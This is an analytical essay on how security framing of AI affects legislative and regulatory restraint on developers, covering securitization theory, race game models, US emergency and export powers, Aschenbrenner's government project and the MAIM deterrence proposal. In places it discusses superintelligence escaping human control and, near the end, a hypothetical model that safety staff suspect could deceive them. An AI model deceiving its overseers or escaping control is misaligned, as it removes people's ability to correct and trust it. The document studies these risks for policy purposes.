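# Securitization of AI and its effect on civilian regulatory restraint

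## What securitization means and which restraints are at stake

Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside ordinary politics. International relations scholars in Copenhagen developed the concept in the last years of the Cold War to explain why governments treat some dangers as matters of national security and leave others, sometimes deadlier ones, to everyday policy. Researchers have since applied it to migration, epidemics, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

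AI is an obvious candidate for securitization because governments increasingly treat frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time) as national-security assets. The same models are also the subject of ordinary bills, safety rules and lawsuits. Does security framing move decisions about AI away from legislatures, civilian agencies and courts? And does it loosen or tighten the limits on the companies that develop the models? A decision that leaves the legislature may not free developers to do as they like, so the link between the two has to be tested empirically.

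### Moves and audiences

Securitization theory builds on the philosopher John L. Austin's observation, in lectures he gave in 1955, that some sentences perform an action instead of describing something. A couple who say "I do" at a wedding, for example, are getting married. The political scientist Ole Wæver applied this idea to the word "security" in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995). When a representative of the state calls a development a security problem, the speaker moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver concluded that, by definition, something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one, so the label does not depend on whether the danger is real.

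Three years later, *Security* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) built this idea into a full theory and added a condition. The book became the founding text of the Copenhagen School. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, sets out the sequence. A securitizing actor, such as a political leader, bureaucracy, lobbyist or pressure group, tells an audience that something threatens the existence of a referent object and that the threat calls for urgent, extraordinary measures. Securitization succeeds if the audience accepts both the description of the threat and the measures; otherwise, the actor has made only a securitizing move.

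The referent object is what the actor says is under threat and has a legitimate claim to survive. It is often the state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on the theory, also lists an industry or a whole economy, a national or religious community, a local ecosystem, and even a single species. "Existential" distinguishes the threat from a merely serious problem. Wæver reasoned that once a state ceases to exist as a sovereign unit, all its other questions become irrelevant, so a threat of that kind has to come first. An actor who persuades others of this has in effect exempted the issue from governments' usual weighing of one good against another. Extraordinary measures, such as secrecy, emergency orders or bypassing a legislature, are the actions that then set aside normal rules.

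Terrorism is the standard example of securitization. Far more people die each year in traffic accidents than in terrorist attacks, as Critical Legal Thinking notes, yet societies accept road deaths. After September 11, 2001, governments (the actors) presented terrorism as a primary threat to their societies (the referent object). Legislatures and much of the public (the audiences) went along with surveillance programs, suspensions of civil rights and wars that they would hardly have accepted as a response to car crashes.

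Users of the theory have had the most trouble with the role of the audience. *WMD, WMD, WMD*, an article on how officials securitize through repeated ambiguous phrases, points out that the 1998 account treats securitizing speech both as something that takes effect when spoken, like a wedding vow, and as an argument, which takes effect only if it convinces somebody. *'Securitization' revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) observes that Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde also left the test of acceptance vague. The argument has to gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but nobody has settled how to detect resonance. One scholar proposed looking for a change in policy, but policy changes by degrees, and it is not clear how much change would be enough.

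A securitizing move often has several audiences, and they disagree. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka cite Paul Roe's study of the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003. Prime Minister Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won Parliament's agreement. Roe distinguishes moral support, which Blair lacked, from the formal support that allowed the policy to go ahead. The group whose consent empowers someone to act is the "enabling audience," and in a democracy it is frequently the legislature. Lawmakers therefore sometimes vote for the exceptional powers themselves rather than being bypassed.

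### Why Wæver wanted less security

Desecuritization means moving an issue from security treatment back to ordinary political bargaining. Wæver called for "less security, more politics!" because he thought desecuritization was usually the better outcome.

Part of Wæver's reasoning was that elites decide what counts as security, so people who press them for unwanted change face an opponent who can rewrite the rules at any time. His main case was the communist governments of Eastern Europe, which regarded almost any contact between their own societies and the West as potentially destabilizing. A challenge that crossed a certain threshold gave them a pretext to act against the challengers. Western supporters of détente, the easing of tension between the blocs, therefore tried to remove some of the threats these governments felt, so that they would have fewer excuses to act. Wæver thinks this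 policy softened the regimes before the revolutions of 1989, but he does not credit it with the revolutions themselves. He reads 1989 as a securitizing claim that failed because the ruling elites had lost confidence in their own story, and nobody at the center wanted to issue the call to order when the crisis came.

He also doubted that security thinking fits every serious problem. The concept grew out of contests between states, in which one side tries to impose its will on another, and it still evokes state-led defense against an enemy. Environmental damage, by contrast, is mostly unintentional. Calling it a security issue may mobilize people, as Buzan conceded, but it also steers the response toward institutions built for a different kind of danger. The same doubt applies to AI, since some of the dangers people describe involve an adversary and others are accidents.

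Some critics of the Copenhagen School do not share this preference and hold that the climate crisis is dire enough to deserve emergency treatment. Baele and Thomson trace the disagreement to the original theory's assumption that a securitizing move necessarily leaves less room for political contestation.

Research on AI law needs to test the assumption that securitization takes an issue out of ordinary procedure. If an issue counts as securitized only once officials have stepped outside ordinary procedure, then finding that securitized issues leave ordinary procedure is circular. Researchers can avoid this by first identifying the securitizing move, which is observable because somebody said or did it in public, and then separately examining what happened to the law. Some moves will turn out to have had no effect, and others may have produced an ordinary statute.

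### Routine, risk and scale

Scholars usually grouped as the Paris School hold that speeches and emergencies account for only part of the growth of security. In *Security Practices*, Balzacq, Basaran and colleagues (2010) argue that the Copenhagen School paid too much attention to what politicians say and neglected the daily work of security professionals: police, soldiers, customs officers, border guards, intelligence services and the private companies that serve them. These professionals exchange data, build up expertise and compete with one another over tasks. They seldom need to speak of an emergency, and often describe their work as the normal upkeep of order. Balzacq and colleagues contend, for example, that a government that brings its armed forces into counter-terrorism at home cannot simply restore the earlier arrangement after the crisis, because the deployment has reshuffled the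 professions involved and blurred the line between policing and war.

If they are right, a security agency could gain a lasting role in AI without any dramatic declaration. It might do so through a testing agreement, a clearance requirement for certain staff or a seat on a standing committee, and each step would look like administration. A researcher who searched only for speeches about survival would miss all of these steps. However, if the wider view counts every contact between a company and a security agency as securitization, it becomes hard to say what falls outside the term.

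Corry's *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012), an article on climate politics, distinguishes threats from risks. A threat is a direct danger to survival from an external enemy, to be defended against by exceptional means. A risk is a set of conditions that could lead to harm and that must be governed over the long term. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) finds both patterns in American documents on AI and compares what they justify with what normal politics justifies. Threat language justifies secrecy and unconstrained action, while risk language justifies precaution, including safety margins. Normal politics allows trade-offs against other goods.

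Risk-based securitization, the middle category, means treating an issue as a lasting hazard to be managed by precaution and rules. Flood protection is an example. An authority that builds its dikes higher than the worst flood on record has no enemy and declares no emergency, but it also does not give up the extra height whenever money is short. This category matters for AI because it shows how security language could lead to inspections and safety standards, a possibility that is easy to miss in the original theory, which stresses exceptional measures.

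The Copenhagen School had concentrated on the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups cast one another as threats, partly because it is hard to find an audience for securitization on a larger scale. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) extended the theory to that larger scale. Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as all of humanity, and it can gather many national securitizations around one danger. A warning that AI could cause human extinction is a macrosecuritizing move. But humanity has no parliament that could serve as the enabling audience, so national governments have to act on the warning, and they have national referent objects of their own to protect. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a 2024 essay that applies scholar Nathan Sears's work to AI, takes a pessimistic view of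 this conflict, arguing that in the twentieth century the defense of the nation tended to win out over the defense of humanity, which left plausible existential threats in place.

In AI policy, rivalry framing is the claim that AI is a strategic asset and that the danger is a rival state getting ahead. Hazard framing is the claim that the AI systems themselves, or their misuse, are the danger to security.

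### What counts as civilian restraint

Civilian restraint means limits on AI developers that legislatures, civilian regulators, courts or American states set or enforce. The main forms are statutes, licensing, liability, state laws and court review, which differ in when they take effect and who must act first.

A statute imposes a legal duty, such as testing a model before release or reporting serious incidents, and usually attaches a penalty for noncompliance. Licensing goes further by requiring a regulator's approval before the developer may proceed. Governments commonly license new medicines and nuclear power stations, and the applicant must show that the product is safe enough. Liability requires no advance approval, but people harmed by a model can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to take care. Secrecy especially weakens liability, because a plaintiff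 who cannot obtain a company's test records will struggle to prove negligence.

Because the United States is a federation, a state legislature can create duties, licenses or liability on its own, and a company that sells nationwide may find it simplest to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. Federal law or policy can override state laws, which is called preemption. A new federal statute can therefore add restraint or remove it, depending on which state laws it displaces.

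Court review is a less direct restraint, because judges decide whether an agency, a state or a company has acted within the law. A court may order a reluctant agency to enforce a limit, but it may also free a developer from a limit that the government had no authority to impose. A strong judiciary therefore does not by itself mean strict rules for AI companies.

The definition excludes other kinds of limit, some of which can be strongly binding, such as conditions the armed forces write into a contract or a president's classified order. It also excludes a company's voluntary promise, unless a regulator or a court can enforce it. Some limits are harder to classify. In the United States, for example, the Commerce Department is a civilian agency, but it administers export controls whose purpose is national security. In such cases, who makes the decision in practice and what outsiders can do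 about it are more informative than which agency is formally responsible.

### Venue, stringency and reviewability

Debates about securitization tend to group several effects together. Martin (2022), in *Climate Change and Global Security*, reports the usual criticism, that securitization is linked to wider executive power, secrecy and the suspension of individual rights. These effects may well occur together, but they are distinct. For example, a president who gains power over AI companies can use it to block a model or to approve one with little scrutiny. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of policy in the United States, the European Union and China, securitization theory explains how AI reached the security agenda but gives limited insight into how governments then act on the threat. Filling that gap requires separate judgments of venue,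 stringency and reviewability in each case.

**Venue** is the body that makes the decision: a legislature, a civilian agency, a court, the executive or a security agency. It can change over the life of a single measure. When lawmakers pass a broad statute that lets the president act whenever national security requires it, the legislature is the venue for the vote, but the executive is mostly the venue afterwards. The Iraq vote was similar, so an account that covered only the vote would suggest that Parliament was in control, while one that covered only the conduct of the war would suggest that it was absent.

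**Stringency** is how far a measure delays, limits or stops what a developer may do. It has to be judged against what companies already do, because a rule that only repeats existing practice adds no restraint, however severe its wording. It also depends on enforcement. A heavy fine that no regulator has the staff to pursue may restrain a developer less than a modest delay that applies to every release. A government can also lower stringency by blocking a rule that was about to take effect, even if it leaves every existing rule in place.

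**Reviewability** is whether a decision is public, reasoned, and open to challenge and reversal. A decision can have some of these qualities without the others. An agency may publish an order without giving its reasons, for example, and a court may examine a classified order behind closed doors. Reviewability is particularly at risk when security bodies are involved. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, describes their distinctive capacity to classify information and restrict who takes part in strategic programs. A critic without access to the evidence can still object to a decision but will struggle to show that it was wrong.

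Four invented decisions illustrate how far the measures can diverge.

| Decision | Venue | Stringency | Reviewability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A legislature requires developers to publish a safety plan of their own design | Legislature | Low | High |
| A regulator, acting under a public statute, refuses a license for a new model and gives its reasons | Civilian agency | High | High |
| A security agency forbids the release of a model by classified order | Security agency | High | Low |
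| The executive privately tells officials to stop enforcing a testing rule, because a rival state has no such rule | Executive | Low | Low |

The classified ban shows that a government can control a developer tightly without democratic procedure. It takes the decision away from the legislature and out of public view, yet it binds the company more tightly than the published safety plan could. Someone concerned only with the danger from the model might prefer it. But low reviewability also affects how long a strict limit lasts. The official who imposed the ban in private can lift it in private, perhaps in exchange for something else the government wants from the company, and the people it protected may never learn that it existed.

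## The case that security framing weakens restraint

Critics of the AI race argue that security framing, mainly rivalry framing, both moves decisions out of public view and loosens the limits on developers. Their argument begins with the idea of survival and ends with the repeal of particular rules.

### How talk of a race removes limits

Wæver had already described the first step, in which a threat to survival takes priority over everything else. A legislature considering a testing rule ordinarily weighs the drawbacks of delay against the harm that testing might prevent. If lawmakers believe that the country could lose its independence to a rival with better AI, even a small chance that the delay decides the contest seems to outweigh the accidents that testing might prevent.

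When AI is framed as a security race, delay is seen as helping the rival. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in 2025, said the United States had to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." Supporters of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws similarly argued that America would otherwise lose to China. A rule's merits hardly matter to this argument, because good and bad rules both cause delay.

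Security framing encourages secrecy, since a government does not publish what might help an adversary. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that racing encourages secrecy, which makes proper public debate about the risks harder. Secrecy also favors the executive, which holds the classified information and can act faster than a legislature. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, consider the extreme case of a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The winning state would have built it quickly, in secret and without public input, and the few people who controlled it would hold a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country.

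Finally, companies use security language to resist rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects examples from the advice that AI companies sent the White House in March 2025. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google asked for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models, arguing partly that a single national framework would protect national security. The tactic predates the current AI race. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. But AI companies also used security language to ask for things other than fewer rules. Anthropic, for example, wanted federal agencies to build the capacity to assess any powerful model quickly.

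### The "Regulation Sacrifice"

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the resulting doctrine the "Regulation Sacrifice." On this view, a country gains more security by getting ahead sooner than by making AI safer through oversight, so it should win first and regulate afterwards. He accepts that AI poses real security problems but argues that deregulation solves them only under three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead lasts, that regulation is burdensome enough to matter in a race, and that arriving first brings a net gain in security.

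Abiri's main evidence on whether a lead can last is how fast Chinese models caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between anonymous answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and nearly twelve times its private AI investment. Abiri credits falling costs, the open release of many models, and researchers who take their know-how with them when they change jobs.

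These figures made China look closer to lasting parity than it was, partly because gaps on a test shrink when both sides approach the maximum score. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were still some months behind the best American models, and the leading laboratories had stronger unreleased ones. So the American lead has survived, but it is short. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if even a year of superiority brought decisive benefits. His opponents can add that a lead of a few months is worth more when AI is improving quickly.

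Abiri's evidence on the burden of regulation comes mostly from other industries. The British financial regulator's "sandbox," in which firms test new products under supervision, cut the average time to authorization by 40 percent. After Congress reformed American drug reviews in 1992 and again later, the median review time fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9. He also points out that China regulates its own developers, and that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by roughly six months, so American restraint does not give China the one-sided advantage that opponents of restraint describe.

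These examples suggest that design and staffing largely determine how slow a rule is, but they do not show that rules impose no burden. Ten months is quick for a drug but very slow for an AI model. Two of Abiri's arguments conflict here, because a ten-month review could use up an entire lead that lasts only months. Some of his evidence is also irrelevant, such as a survey of institutional investors about digital assets that he offers as early data on AI regulation. He does admit that badly designed rules can be expensive, and cites the Dodd-Frank Act, a banking law that was passed after the 2008 financial crisis and raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

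Abiri tests the net security gain over three periods. In the near term he expects cheap false images, recordings and news stories. The tools against them are labels that record where a file came from, disclosure duties for platforms, and liability, all of which depend on regulation. He notes that companies had voluntarily promised such labels but mostly failed to introduce them on a large scale. In the medium term he worries about biological weapons. Guarding against them requires screening DNA orders and testing models before release, since a developer cannot recall a model that others have downloaded. In the long term he fears systems that escape human control, where there may be no second chance.

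This is a good case against abolishing those particular safeguards, but it does not settle whether the new vulnerabilities outweigh the military and intelligence value of being first. Abiri describes the vulnerabilities at length but never estimates that value. He also relies on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, to show how a race would unfold in the most distant period he considers.

### What happened to earlier warnings about humanity

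In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, the political scientist Nathan Sears asked why great powers so often fail to act on threats to humanity as a whole. He looked at ten attempts at macrosecuritization: international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from a nuclear war could cause), global warming, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. He studied three of them in detail.

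Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which someone with a reasonable claim to authority presents a danger as existential for humanity and proposes extraordinary action, but states do not respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralize the danger. Four of the cases Sears studied, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons, were at least partial successes. International atomic control looked promising at first and then failed. Sears found that in the failures, the great powers never agreed that the common danger came first. Instead, a competing view prevailed, which held that the nation needed protection and that strength would provide it.

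Part of this is true by definition. If "failure" means that states did not reduce the danger, nobody needs historical cases to show that failure leaves the danger in place. Gideon Futerman, who brought Sears's work into the AI debate, made this slip in 2024 when he called the victory of national framing "definitionally" dangerous. When a reader objected, he agreed that he had worded it poorly and called the definition slippery.

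The remaining claim, that national framing causes the weak response, could be wrong. To test it, a researcher has to establish which framing prevailed without using what states did afterward as evidence. Otherwise, saying that the national framing prevailed would only restate that states did not cooperate.

The ten cases are also not fully independent, since four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. AI is itself one of the ten. How much the great powers had to give up may explain the outcomes as much as framing does. Protecting the ozone layer required replacing certain industrial chemicals, and non-proliferation required other countries to forgo weapons that the great powers kept. Atomic control would have required the great powers themselves to give up the strongest weapon they had or hoped to have. Controlling superintelligence looks more like atomic control in this respect,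 so Sears's pessimism may be justified even if framing is not the main cause.

Futerman criticized Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had urged the United States to build a healthy lead over China and use part of it for safety. Futerman counted 31 mentions of national security and six of humanity in Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*. Of the essay's seven uses of "existential," three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity.

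Futerman's objection to the plan itself is more serious than the evidence from word counts, which is crude. He argues that a government that had built its lead by treating supremacy as a matter of survival would have to abandon that belief before it could slow down. The historical record is discouraging, since the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb program had failed, and American officials later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Futerman also thinks national securitization would endanger measures that need no emergency, such as technical standards, model evaluations and legal duties, because officials would see them as distractions from the race. When readers asked what alternative remains if a global pause is unlikely, he pointed to this kind of ordinary regulation, provided that a race does not crowd it out.

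### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Governments may have no real choice between these accounts. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, restates a structural argument from international relations. When competition between states is a prisoner's dilemma, each state gains by arming whatever the other does. Both would be better off if neither armed, but no higher authority can enforce an agreement. If competition over AI works this way, rivalry framing merely describes the situation, and a government that preferred to talk about humanity would still have to race.

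Katzke and Futerman reply that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma. In the tables below, State A chooses a row and State B a column, and the first number in each cell is A's payoff. The first table uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers. The second is an illustration that changes only the payoff for racing alone, from 2 to 12.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
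| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. A gets 12 instead of 10 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1. In the trust dilemma, racing is better for A only if B races. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think cooperation could be possible even if the means of checking compliance were far from perfect.

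Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would gain little by racing alone to build superintelligence, because it would have to avoid three dangers to benefit. They start from their opponents' premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could overwhelm any military would also be a mortal danger to the state that built it if that state lost control, and the sudden jump in ability needed for such an advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even a controlled system could let its operators overthrow their own government.

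Mutual suspicion can still produce a race. In one example, American leaders see a 10 percent chance that building superintelligence would end in a loss of control, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they do not. They regard Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so they build it, although they know that it could destroy humanity.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* with a more general model, in which the trust dilemma is one of four possible situations. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and a state that wins by racing has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, with ruinous results for both. If the states regard losing control as bad enough, both pause. If they regard it as somewhat less bad, they face a trust dilemma. When one state is far ahead, the leader may pause while the other races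 to catch up. If both fear defeat more than catastrophe, a race is the only stable outcome. This last situation is most likely when the two are nearly level.

In the model, suppose two evenly matched states are in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology. Their choices then depend on how bad losing control would be compared with how good a safe victory would be. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, a race is the only stable outcome. Between 1.6 and about 8.9, the states face a trust dilemma, and above that each state pauses whatever the other does. These thresholds depend on the assumed risk. If the chance of losing control is 5 percent instead of 15, the lower threshold rises to about 2.9. A government that thinks AI is fairly safe may therefore be in a real prisoner's dilemma, at least by its own estimate.

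Governments act on their beliefs about how valuable it is to win the AI race and how bad it would be to lose control of AI. Winning looks more valuable when AI is framed as a rivalry, and losing control looks worse when it is framed as a hazard. The structural objection therefore treats these beliefs as fixed when political argument can partly change them. Roussel and colleagues believe that concern about losing control has risen enough since 2023 to bring a moratorium closer, but much of their evidence consists of polls, open letters and government initiatives, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump rescinded in 2025.

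### Whether China is racing

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the idea that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Rendall and colleagues think some of these actors probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls typical of the nuclear arms race. The American government has also loosened its export controls on advanced chips several times, which would be odd if national survival depended on the lead.

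China is clearly competing in AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's leadership to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. But neither amounts to a national crash program to build superintelligence, and only such a program would make the argument for racing urgent. Rendall and colleagues worry more that China may feel compelled to race if Americans insist that it already is.

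Even a real race would justify dropping only the rules that slow development significantly. A duty to publish test results that a company already has, for instance, would barely slow it down. A company's wish to avoid scrutiny could explain why a government would abolish such a duty, but pressure from the race cannot.

The trust dilemma supports restraint between states more directly than it supports civilian restraint. Katzke and Futerman's remedy is an agreement not to build superintelligence, which governments would verify partly by using satellites and other intelligence tools to look for very large data centers. Such an agreement could stop developers altogether while giving civilian regulators and courts very little to do.

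## The case that security framing supplies restraint

Some people who fear advanced AI would accept tight limits on developers even if these left civilian regulators with little to do. They think that only a government that sees AI as a national security threat will restrain the companies in time, and that security agencies are better equipped to do this than a new civilian regulator.

Governments have an advantage in testing AI models partly because much of what they know about biological weapons is classified. Testers need such knowledge to judge which of a model's answers are correct, and so whether it could help a novice build a weapon. For this reason, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for mandatory government tests of the safeguards on AI models.

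Security agencies can also act quickly. The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a license requirement without the public consultation that normally precedes an American regulation. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, received such a letter in August 2022 about sales to China and Russia. Nvidia later modified its chips to comply with a broader rule, and in October 2023 the department banned sales of the modified chips to China with a few days' notice. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promised to control any further redesign "the very next day."

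### What existing law allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 so that the government could make industry supply what the country needed in an emergency. Title I lets the president move government contracts to the front of a company's queue and "allocate" materials, services and facilities. In a crisis, officials might use it to claim computing time from a cloud provider. The Institute for Law & AI also imagines a much more aggressive use, reserving scarce AI chips for developers that meet licensing conditions. Title III offers subsidies, loans and purchase commitments, to which the government can attach conditions. Title VII lets the government demand information, and President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order to make developers report safety-test results. It also gives companies a defense against antitrust suits if they make a voluntary agreement that the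 president approves, so competing laboratories could agree on a pace for larger training runs.

The act is much better suited to speeding up production than to stopping it. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used the contract power to get masks and ventilators made sooner. Ball and Frazier (2026) conclude in *Kicking the Tires* that forcing a company to hand over a model for vetting does not fit neatly into any part of the act.

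The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026) places commercial AI in this category. The Commerce Department keeps a list of more than 3,000 items that need a license for some or all destinations, and showing a listed technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. An unlisted item may still need a license if the exporter knows it will help somebody build certain weapons. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics of AI Export Controls* traces these "catch-all" rules to the early 1990s, when officials wanted to control widely available goods that were useful to weapons programs.

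It is unclear which parts or uses of an AI model the export rules cover. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers three possible targets. The clearest is the model's weights, the numbers that anyone with enough computing power can use to run a copy. But customers normally use a model over the internet while the weights stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's own foreign staff. The second is dangerous output, such as the information needed for a cyberattack, which arguably counts as controlled technology. The third is any foreign use of the running model, although export rules have not traditionally covered online software. The rules also generally exempt published information, including freely released software, and a ban on publishing weights could violate constitutional free speech protections.

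The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or national. The president must first declare an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. This requirement is easy to meet in practice, because by 2024 the act had been the main legal basis for 65 of the 71 emergencies declared under the usual procedure since 1976. The government could perhaps use the act to make an American laboratory pass a safety evaluation before selling access to its model overseas. But the act exempts "informational materials," which may include model weights, and it offers no obvious way to stop a release to Americans alone.

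These laws therefore give officials several ways to interfere with a developer but no general power to license models. The Institute for Law & AI asks whether they could support comprehensive oversight and gives the short answer "no." The Civitas Institute argues that the president may not impose vetting before release, citing the Supreme Court's 1952 decision that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War. Officials can partly make up for this lack of legal power with informal pressure. *License to model* (2026), a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer, describes reports that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with approved organizations, while officials examined security concerns.

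### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner believes that government powers over private companies will not be enough once superintelligence is near. In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues, mainly as a forecast, that the American state will take charge of building it. He expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, a government project to be under way by 2028 at the latest, and superintelligence to exist by 2030. He compares this change to the spring of 2020, when officials who had dismissed COVID-19 shut down the country within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. At the end of 2026, private companies still ran the leading laboratories, but his 2028 deadline had not passed.

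Aschenbrenner suggests that the companies might merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture that works for the Defense Department much as Boeing does. He does not expect the military to employ the researchers directly. His most practical reason for government involvement is espionage. Protecting the model weights from a determined Chinese effort to steal them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring and guarded sites, which he thinks only a government can provide. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same argument and says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory already.

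He also objects to letting a chief executive command what could be the most powerful weapon in the world. He argues that courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long kept the American armed forces in check, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Ordinary regulation, in his view, would be too slow. He imagines a year in which the situation changes every week and safety measurements look ambiguous. In this scenario, officials are deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months when they learn that China has stolen the weights. He compares making such decisions to fighting a war.

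A lead over China matters in this argument because America could use it to make AI safer. In another chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner suggests that the leading country might pause for six months at a critical moment, or move much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. He dismisses an early treaty, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. Under his plan, once America had clearly won, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

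The plan depends heavily on the size of the lead. A six-month pause would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but would be three times as long as a two-month lead. With only two months, Aschenbrenner writes, the United States would "almost certainly race, no holds barred." The actual American lead is a matter of months, much closer to the situation he fears than to the one he hopes for. His answer would be to lock down the laboratories and build faster, but a rival that saw the United States pulling ahead would have reason to respond.

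### Restraint by threat of sabotage

That response is the basis of *Superintelligence Strategy*, by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang. They regard AI as a national-security matter but oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that satellites could easily spot the site and that China would not wait for the project to finish. Rivals would have reason to disable it first, whether they feared its success or a loss of control.

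Katzke and Futerman use the same danger to argue against racing, and Hendrycks and colleagues base a policy on it, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that discovered a threatening project might first spy on it, then quietly corrupt its training data or software. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, use missiles. An owner could bury the data center, but construction would take three to five times as long, and insiders and hackers could still get in. Knowing this, no state would bid for dominance, and superintelligence would arrive later than it otherwise would.

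Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect this standoff to stay safe by itself. They want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to build large data centers far from cities, and to accept inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence but doubts that it could do more than slow AI down. It also warns that if developers learned to protect their projects against hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Another weakness is that MAIM puts a project at risk as soon as any rival believes it is too dangerous. A foreign intelligence service would in effect set the limit, on evidence that the developer might never see and could not challenge before the attack.

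At home, the same authors want something closer to civilian restraint. Besides testing, they propose that civil courts presume a developer partly responsible when somebody uses its model to cause grave harm, such as by building a weapon of mass destruction. They prefer this to licensing because good safety practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

### Emergency powers and a review agency

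Other proposals would have the government plan how to intervene before a crisis occurs. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company that uses a new model to automate its own research. The model speeds up progress tenfold, safety staff suspect that it could deceive them, and worried employees do not know whom in the government to call. The paper proposes a hotline for those employees and resident inspectors inside the company, like those the government already places at nuclear plants. A dedicated unit would forecast dangerous abilities, write response plans with agreed triggers, and rehearse them.

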